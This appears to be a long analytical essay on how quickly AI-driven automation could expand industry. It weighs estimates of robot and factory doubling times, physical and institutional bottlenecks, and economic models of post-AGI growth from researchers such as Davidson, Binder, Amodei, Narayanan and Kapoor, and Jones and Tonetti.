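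A self-replicating factory on the Moon would have to make its parts from rock, whereas von Neumann's machine used ready-made ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe one design from a 1980 NASA summer study of this problem. A 100-ton "seed" would land, unpack itself and grow outward in a circle, which would keep transport distances short. It would make its own weight in new equipment in about a year. At that rate, it would weigh about 100,000 tons after ten years.

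The designers expected the factory to make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed and to import the rest, such as computer chips, from Earth. Even if only 4 per cent of the weight had to be imported, growing to 100,000 tons would require about 4,000 tons of imports, 40 times the weight of the seed. A factory that makes nearly all of its own parts can still grow only as fast as someone supplies the rest.

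Later designs were meant for the desert. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes solar-powered machines, proposed by the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, that would turn dirt into machine parts and solar panels. The system would double every six months and, according to the magazine, could grow from the size of a football field to cover the continent in ten years. Ten years allows 20 doublings, which would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, slightly less than Delaware. But because the growth is exponential, six more years would be enough for North America, so the magazine was much less wrong about the time than about the area.

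Nobody has built a machine that can fully reproduce itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* cites the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts, and treats printed motors and electronics as the next step. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that the smallest technological system that can now reproduce itself is the entire economy. Recent estimates of how fast machines could multiply therefore start from economic data.

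### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave the best-known recent account in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. Physical work is more varied than AI research and leaves less data to learn from. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

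In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones let it advise each worker from moment to moment, and it reorganizes whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better advice could double what each worker produces and better management could triple what firms produce. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

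That seems too high. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so this kind of move could not double their number. Good advice also may not speed up a worker who has to wait for a slow machine. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller gain from better management. In a typical American industry, a plant near the top produces about 50 per cent more than the average one from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, which would add roughly 15 per cent to output.

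In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more machines. The machines would reproduce as a group, with some factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, but no single robot would copy itself. Many of the robots might be humanoid at first, because people designed today's equipment for human hands, but more specialized shapes would probably replace them.

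The third stage relies on very small machines. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight through which to absorb materials. This stage depends on the kind of molecular manufacturing that Drexler and Smalley argued about. Davidson accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might reach it without the second stage, but his estimates of the first doubling don't require it.

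### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it. One way is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, or six times as much if it also matched a very productive worker, which would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

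But the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. If the robot population doubled quickly, it would require new factories, whose full cost would have to be paid almost at once. If a fifth of the robot's price covers factory costs spread over ten years, having to recover those costs within a single doubling would raise the doubling time from 5 months to about 13. If the whole price covered factory costs, the doubling time would rise to about two years.

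Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years by similar reasoning, then lower this to about a year or less because AI could take over the thinking that robot makers now pay people to do.

A payback time in dollars is a poor measure of how fast robots could build more robots, though. A robot's work would be worth $240,000 because human workers are scarce, and it would be worth far less if there were billions of robots. The payback time reflects how profitable the first robots would be, rather than how much steel, electricity and machine time it takes to make another one. Davidson and Hadshar themselves put less weight on this estimate.

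Their other estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value and used $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (Forethought prints these figures in billions but must mean trillions, since official data put all US private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion.) If all that added value took the form of new factories and machines, it would equal the existing stock in 2.1 years.

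The doubling would come sooner, because the new machines could help build others before the two years ended. With continuous reinvestment, the stock would double in about 17 months. If 8 per cent of the stock wore out every year, doubling would take about 21 months. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to run the factories well enough to cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The paper's main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years", and the summary table prints both formulas upside down. More importantly, the estimate covers only manufacturing, and mines, power stations and railways would have to double as well.

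### The whole supply chain

Binder (2026) uses government tables that record what every American industry buys from every other in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. In the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he divides the economy into 398 sectors and adds the equipment each one needs, how fast it wears out, robots at $30,000 each, and the computers to run them. He then finds the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced. Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate this rate, in separate work on economic growth.

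For an economy with only one product, the calculation is simple:

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacements) ÷ capital

Suppose that producing a dollar's worth of output a year requires 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings. Each dollar of output uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and wears out 5 cents' worth of machines and buildings. The other 45 cents can go into new ones, so capital can grow at 60 per cent a year. If the growth is continuous, capital doubles in about 14 months. Binder does this calculation for all sectors at once, so steelmaking in the model can't grow faster than its supply of ore.

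| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, factories running at the pace of a national emergency | 1.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, factories running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Emergency pace, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, with cheaper equipment and the best methods from any period since 1947 | 4 to 8 months |

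The first three results allow for some construction delays and harder mining. Robots and chips would be a small part of this economy, so making them ten times as expensive would not slow its growth much. Binder gets similar results from data for other rich countries.

The shortest doubling times rely on old methods because industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less equipment per ton of steel than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. In a fast-growing economy, it would also make sense to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so there would be little point in paying extra for that durability.

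The US economy couldn't start growing this fast immediately, because it produces too many services and consumer goods and not enough machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would put the doubling time closer to two years than one.

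The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. They are less sure that automated research would do so by itself.

### Thousands of inputs

The table has 398 rows, but a single row for semiconductors can't show whether one specialized lens or chemical is limiting production of the most advanced chips. When a reader raised this problem, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delivery times by building more chip factories. But he granted that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector and said he hadn't investigated this in detail.

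People might also have to keep doing some of the work. Binder calculates that if they were needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This argument is strong if people can change jobs easily, but weaker if the task takes ten years to learn or if the remaining jobs are scattered among remote mines and small suppliers, as Lee expects. The lunar factory had the same problem with its last 4 per cent. A few years of training and investment might remove these difficulties, but neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar have shown how machines would do every job in even one complete supply chain.

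### What repeated doubling adds up to

At the latest growth rate of 9 per cent a year, the world's 5 million industrial robots would double in number in about 8 years. If they doubled every year instead, there would be about 5 billion after ten years.

Growth could speed up with experience, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total time would approach six years but never reach it, however many doublings there were.

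| Years from the start | Robots at 9% growth a year | Robots doubling every year | Robots if growth speeds up after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 3 | 6.5 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| 4.5 | 7.4 million | 113 million | 320 million |
| 5.25 | 7.9 million | 190 million | 2.6 billion |
| 5.6 | 8.1 million | 250 million | 20 billion |
| 6 | 8.4 million | 320 million | No finite number |
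| 10 | 12 million | 5.1 billion | No finite number |

The formula reaches infinity after 2 years if growth speeds up after every doubling, and after 10 years if it speeds up after every five doublings. Limits on energy and materials, which the formula leaves out, would stop growth before then.

In their 2026 interview, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. The mathematics gives this some support. On a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates only if returns to research effort are above 1. An automated factory that can build another like it already produces exponential growth, even if nobody improves the design, and any steady improvement makes the growth faster than exponential. But this advantage depends on first automating the whole supply chain, which is a much bigger task than automating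 AI research.

### Experience curves stretched too far

Davidson and MacAskill also made a case for doubling times of about a week. The calculation in *The Industrial Explosion* gives an even shorter time. It starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and supposes that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three, it would fall from a year to less than nine hours.

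No factory has come near that speed. Engineers have little or no evidence that a single experience curve continues through 30 doublings, and the curves that Davidson and Hadshar use don't all measure the same thing. Most relate cost to the number of units produced. The most favourable one, for Moore's law, relates cost to research spending, so they must assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. A reader noted that the usual curves based on chip production imply that halving the cost takes roughly two doublings, not the 0.2 in their table.

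Counting from today's few humanoids also exaggerates the room for growth, because factories, mines and power stations would have to expand too, and the world already has many of them. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 500 times that, so the whole industrial system could double only nine times. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, it would fall to about six and a half weeks. That would still be astonishingly fast, but much slower than doubling every nine hours.

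In a LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it made. Davidson thought this would probably produce one large gain. A superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot might reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then continue along the same curve. He accepted that experience curves can flatten until research produces a new kind of technology.

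*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments for annual growth above 30 per cent and finds high confidence unwarranted for a similar reason. It cautions that such forecasts use economic models outside the conditions where anyone has seen them work. This concern applies much more strongly to doublings in days than to Binder's doubling in about a year, which at least uses existing equipment and methods.

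### Are fruit flies a good model for factories?

Davidson and Hadshar also use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in 7 days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could therefore become 202 adults in 8 days, doubling about every 29 hours. Populations of rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks.

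Davidson and Hadshar originally described growth on a timescale of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design, just as machines can travel faster than a cheetah. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. He said machines might reproduce faster than flies, or flies might be too simple to compare with machines that have to rebuild a whole economy.

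Fruit flies also eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a factory has to get metal out of rock. According to another reader, an animal needs only about 1 megajoule for each kilogram it adds, compared with about 100 for industrial machinery. Davidson replied that duckweed, a tiny floating plant, makes its own food and can still double in a few days. But duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it does not need to smelt anything. Flies and duckweed show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are poor evidence about how long it takes to copy a steelworks.

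### A power system that doubles in weeks

Energy is a better guide to the limits, because a factory that runs on solar power can't reproduce faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. With today's technology, supplying that energy takes about a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder asks how short this time could become if engineers designed the whole system to reproduce quickly.

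His panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, and has to last only one year. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes roughly 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would supply 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would take about 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

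A complete system also needs cables, equipment to raise the voltage, and batteries for the night. Binder chooses batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With these and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to about 10 days. Including the factories that make all the parts, and the time to build those factories, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. Across several designs, this minimum stays between about 10 days and a month, even with a 12-day delay at every step in the supply chain.

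This is stronger evidence for fast growth than the fruit flies, because Binder lists the materials and energy needed for each part. But nobody has built the system. Engineers have not made perovskite panels of this kind on a large scale, and they have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and size the factories. World reserves of caesium, an ingredient of the panels, would run out when the system produced about five times as much power as the world now uses, though a different design might not need caesium.

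The whole economy would not double in weeks even if its power system could. Binder finds that, with today's production methods, completely free energy would shorten the economy's fastest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit how fast the economy could grow. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because their supply chains are longer and more complicated.

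### Replicating probes

The Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg took self-replication much further in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They imagined machines taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more, so the work would speed up, and they calculated that it could be finished in about 31 years. About six hours of the Sun's total output would then be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy. Each probe would build copies of itself on arrival.

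They were studying why we see no sign of aliens. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, that is harder to explain, because visitors could have come from many galaxies besides our own. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Sandberg discussed the plan's technological assumptions, including better automation. That assumption is the difficult part for machine reproduction. The calculation shows that energy and material would not prevent such a project, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that can make all its own parts.

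The astronomer David Kipping has since used a simpler model. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the model depends mainly on how often galaxies start sending out probes, how fast the probes travel and when the first ones appear. Kipping avoids specifying the machinery because guesses about advanced technology tend to prove wrong, as astronomers' belief in canals on Mars did. The lack of visible probes might mean that self-replication is harder than it looks, or that nobody is out there to build them.

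### Who would want so many machines?

Doubling every year requires continually putting nearly all of the output into more machines. Davidson points out that people now consume about 80 per cent of what the economy produces and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, he says, growth would be five times slower than his estimates, so a one-year doubling would take five years.

Binder expects an automated economy to reinvest more because robots could run new factories, whereas today a new factory is of limited use without workers. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months, as would its supply of goods for people. A reader of his series wondered who would buy a new car every other day. Others replied that growth need not serve consumers, because governments might use the machines in an arms race.

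Competition between countries could make it difficult to restrain growth. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's output. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that even twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, discusses why this pressure makes deliberately slow growth unstable. But governments sometimes limit profitable or militarily useful technologies, and the first stage would depend on human workers, who could refuse to take part.

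A reader of the interview objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. The objection is fair, and Binder partly concedes it. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

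## Would physical limits keep even a superintelligence slow?

Physical limits would almost certainly stop a superintelligence from transforming the world in a few days. They probably wouldn't hold it to today's pace, because large projects now lose much of their time to queues, paperwork and repeated mistakes. The main dispute is over how long such projects would take without those delays. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the strongest sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

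### How long things take now

George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, argues from his experience of making hardware that thinking faster would seldom solve hardware problems sooner. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he replies to a scenario that includes data centres in the ocean and asks whether it allows for barnacles. He also describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the soldering oven, all problems he thinks people can manage.

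Some of these delays are much longer than necessary. The table compares usual times with cases where people did the same thing, or something similar, faster.

| Step | Usual time | A faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods from China | About 3 weeks by sea | A few days by air |
| Making a chip | About 3 months | Some weeks less for a rush order |
| Building a chip factory | About 38 months in the United States | About 19 months in Taiwan |
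| Connecting a power plant to the US grid | Nearly 5 years for plants opened in 2023 | Less than 2 years for plants opened in 2008 |
| Environmental approval of a large project | 4.5 years on average in the United States, 2010 to 2018 | About 10 months, including construction, for a German gas terminal |
| Testing and approving a vaccine | Often about 10 years | 9 months for Covid-19 |

None of the faster cases required anyone more intelligent than a human.

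As Hotz points out, more intelligence would not make a cargo ship go faster. But a system could pay for air freight or find a supplier nearby. If it knew three weeks ahead what it would need, it could also order early enough that the voyage caused no delay.

A chip takes three months to make because manufacturers build it in layers, through hundreds of steps that must happen in order. It spends part of that time waiting for free machines, so better scheduling or spare machines could shorten the process, but the processing itself would still take weeks. The delay doesn't limit how many chips a factory makes, since new ones start every day. It matters most when a design contains a mistake, because the engineers then wait months to test the correction. A designer who got the design right the first time would avoid that wait.

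The factory figures come from the engineering firm Exyte. Concrete hardens no faster in Taiwan than in Arizona, but Taiwanese builders work around the clock, get permits sooner and have more practice. A superintelligence could plan the work even better and direct robots to do some of it. But it would also need specialized machines that only one or two companies make, and those companies would have to expand too.

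Grid connections have slowed, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Much of the wait is for studies of how each new plant would affect the network. A capable AI could do these quickly, but somebody still has to build the lines and transformers. A company can also avoid the grid. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got a data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. Residents objected to the pollution, and turbine makers soon had years of orders to fill, so this approach might not work for a hundred companies at once.

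Permits are a political limit more than a physical one. An AI system could write an environmental report in an afternoon, but officials would still have to read it and courts would still hear challenges. Governments can move faster when they want to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany waived the usual environmental assessment for gas import terminals and opened the first one about ten months later. A government that feared a rival's robot factories might waive assessments for its own factories too.

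Medical trials are harder to speed up. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. If a superintelligence had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have got it two days sooner. Manufacturing and testing took most of the remaining 11 months. In one trial, some of the 30,000 volunteers had to catch the virus in daily life before anyone could tell whether the vaccine worked. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been quicker, but regulators and many doctors consider that unethical for a dangerous disease with no cure.

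More intelligence could make drug trials smaller by producing more effective drugs. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But some side effects take years to appear, however well the drug works.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates how much such delays would matter in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He finds it implausible that these copies would transform the world in seconds or days, and equally implausible that they would add very little.

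Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories and too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might not help them much until someone builds a bigger accelerator. The limits he lists are scarce data, the speed of the outside world, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, the laws and habits of human societies, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

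Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that major discoveries, such as new kinds of microscope and the gene-editing method CRISPR, come perhaps once a year and together account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on hundreds at the same time. He therefore thinks a large supply of talent could make them at least ten times as frequent. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect about a century of technological progress in a decade.

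If these discoveries came ten times as often but the other half of progress didn't speed up, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years would yield roughly 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei gets a higher figure because he thinks nearly everything else follows from the major discoveries.

His best example is also less clear than he suggests. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, and he says they took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. But they worked out what CRISPR was for only after they noticed in 2005 that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses. They found the matches in large genome databases, which barely existed in the 1980s. A genius in 1987 would have had to wait for much of that evidence, or collect it.

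Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year. Cell experiments take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and scientists often need the result of one before they can design the next. Even the Covid vaccines needed some time, though he thinks regulators could have approved them in about two months. If each attempt at a new treatment took a year, five attempts in a row would still fit within his timeline of 5 to 10 years. Ageing is harder, because proving directly that a drug helps people live to 150 would take many decades. Researchers would need an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted how long someone would live.

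He later repeated the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about the dangers. In it he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to use that power, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI would spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

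### Does adoption take decades?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to cause most of the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A review in the online law journal Jotwell explains the three stages they distinguish. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. Narayanan adds in his slides for the World Bank that tests of a model don't measure whether products based on it are useful.

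Electricity is an example of slow diffusion. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Many factories had a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with one big motor saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the whole factory.

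In a 2026 article with Justin Curl, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to law. Rules restrict who may give legal advice, and judges can read only so many documents. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI, each may file more arguments for the other to answer, so more intelligence could make the case longer. Séb Krier makes a similar point in Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, complaining that people dismiss lawsuits, regulation and old computer systems with a vague remark about competitive pressure.

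But competition helped electricity spread, partly because new factories could use a better layout from the start. A new company run by AI systems from its first day wouldn't have to persuade staff to change their habits, though it would still need permits and customers.

Slow adoption may also be due more to the limits of today's AI than to institutions. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they lack some basic abilities to learn. A firm has to reorganize its work around a tool that can't learn on the job, but it might need to reorganize far less for a system that learned like a good new employee. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt such a system.

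Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) partly because some readers had adopted their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They found this strange, since a single product is little evidence about a process that takes decades. For the same reason, a single impressive product would be weak evidence against their view. Large companies replacing most of their old procedures within a year or two would be stronger evidence.

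Some critics mainly object to the word "normal". Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that such a future should be called normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong from May 2026, grants that the normal-technology view could be right about the labour market in 2035. The argument for that view is strongest for an AI system that obeys the law and sells its services to existing organizations, and is much less reassuring about one that ignores the law or that a government uses in an emergency.

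Tom Reed thinks slow adoption would hold back the AI systems themselves. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that nobody becomes good at a task without practising it, and that for most tasks the necessary data don't exist. The internet is full of computer code, but it has no comparable record of how people negotiate a ceasefire or close an investment deal. A laboratory couldn't simulate the missing data, because customers reveal their preferences only when somebody offers them something. An AI system that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at the laboratory's own tests and might be no better at running a company.

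This is convincing for politics and business, where success depends on how other people react, but less so for physics and engineering, where known laws often allow useful simulations. And an AI system that was much better than people at learning might need only a little practice outside the data centre. Reed suspects that a laboratory could not develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but he may be wrong.

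### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists model bottlenecks as "weak links". One example is Michael Kremer's "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The crew would have died even if every other part of the shuttle had been perfect. If the tasks in an economy are complements, doing some of them extremely well can't make up for doing others badly.

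Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Total output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by about 19 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple output at 0.75.

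The 19 per cent figure holds only if the displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That assumption is generous, since many programmers would not make good electricians, but the difference shows how much the gain depends on whether people can move into the jobs that limit output.

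History gives the argument some support. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected the economy to grow faster than it did.

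Growth can rise above 2 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's full model, where workers can move and automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, it approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones (2026) raised that figure to 13 per cent in slides for a talk in May, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Income in the fast case becomes infinite before 2060, but only if machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model.

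The model relies on some weak data. Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half the measured rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more basic objection. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks because that would be more profitable. The model also treats AI as a better machine. If AI were instead a new kind of worker that companies could copy, the shortage of people might matter much less. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

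Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects machines to be able to do every task that growth requires by about 2030. People might still do some jobs, such as caring for dementia patients, but the economy could grow quickly without automating them. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, and growth would be at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

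This depends on general-purpose robots arriving by around the end of the decade. The blog says ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle, but software still seems to be a large part of the problem. In the RoboColosseum trial, the AI models fell short even though the humanoid's body was capable of the tasks. The blog may be right about what happens after robots can do all the work, but 2030 looks too early for such robots.

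Jones and Tonetti's weak links also differ from Hotz's. In their model, human labour slows growth, and growth explodes once machines do everything. But a fully automated economy would still have to wait three months for a chip. So the model doesn't show that physical delays will keep growth slow, and explaining how machines could do every task doesn't rule those delays out.

Weak links may also offer little protection from harm. Jones notes that when every part of a system is essential, an attacker only has to damage one, so the dangers of AI could arrive sooner than most of its benefits.

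### Nanotechnology within two years?

Cotra expects some technologies to arrive much sooner than Amodei's compressed century suggests. She has written that superhuman AI systems will probably develop things like spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or the kind of molecular nanotechnology Drexler proposed, "a year or two" after they take over research.

Whether that is realistic depends partly on how many experiments must run one after another. Running more tests at once helps only if they don't depend on each other's results. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tried 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds of about a month each. The table gives the total time for a project if each round of building and testing has to wait for the previous one.

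| Rounds needed in sequence | A week per round | A month per round | Three months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 50 | About 1 year | About 4 years | 12.5 years |
| 200 | Almost 4 years | About 17 years | 50 years |

Cotra's timetable for nanotechnology is plausible if the work needs 50 rounds of experiments lasting a week each, but not if it needs 200 rounds lasting a month each. A superintelligence could reduce the number of rounds by predicting results better, and shorten each round by designing faster experiments. Nobody has made a good estimate of how many rounds the work would need or how long each would take.

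Even after someone has designed the spacecraft, energy is a problem. Accelerating one tonne to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world now uses in 67 days, and a real engine would waste much of its energy. A tiny probe would need far less. Two years might be enough to design such a craft or launch something very small, but hardly enough to build a fleet unless the energy supply had already grown enormously.

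Some scholars doubt that technical work can settle disputes like this. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology changes history. That may explain why Narayanan compares AI to electricity while Cotra compares it to a new civilization. But how many experiments a molecular factory would need is an engineering question, even if nobody can answer it yet.

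JS Denain and Anson Ho think both sides have neglected such questions. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), they divide the case for rapid change into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that automating AI research will quickly produce systems far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a few years. That depends on how hard each technology is to build, which almost nobody has tried to work out.

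The proposed method has three steps. Researchers first choose one technology and define it exactly, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. Next, they state their assumptions about AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast the systems think and which robots or other equipment they control. Finally, researchers estimate how long these systems would need, or what resources they would use, and vary the assumptions to see how much the answer changes.

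Denain and Ho know of only one public work that combines a detailed design with assumptions about AI, which is Binder's on a solar power system. They argue that economic models predict output, which may reveal little about when a particular technology will arrive. Output could rise a hundredfold without anyone learning how to reach another star. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for probes comes closer, but it doesn't estimate how much sooner a large AI workforce could carry it out.

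Denain and Ho cite two successes in reply to others who say the future is too uncertain for this kind of work. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach space, 41 years before one did. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they worked. Denain and Ho admit that they picked favorable examples and that the failures might look worse.

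Tsiolkovsky's calculation shows what such work can achieve. By his equation, the starting weight of a rocket rises exponentially with the speed it has to reach, divided by the speed of its exhaust. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, a rocket must start out about 8.5 times as heavy as what reaches orbit. With an exhaust speed of 1.5 kilometres per second, a high estimate for gunpowder, it must be more than 500 times as heavy. The equation ruled out gunpowder and supported hydrogen and oxygen, but it could not have predicted that the first flight into space would come in 1944. Denain and Ho also want to estimate dates, which is harder.

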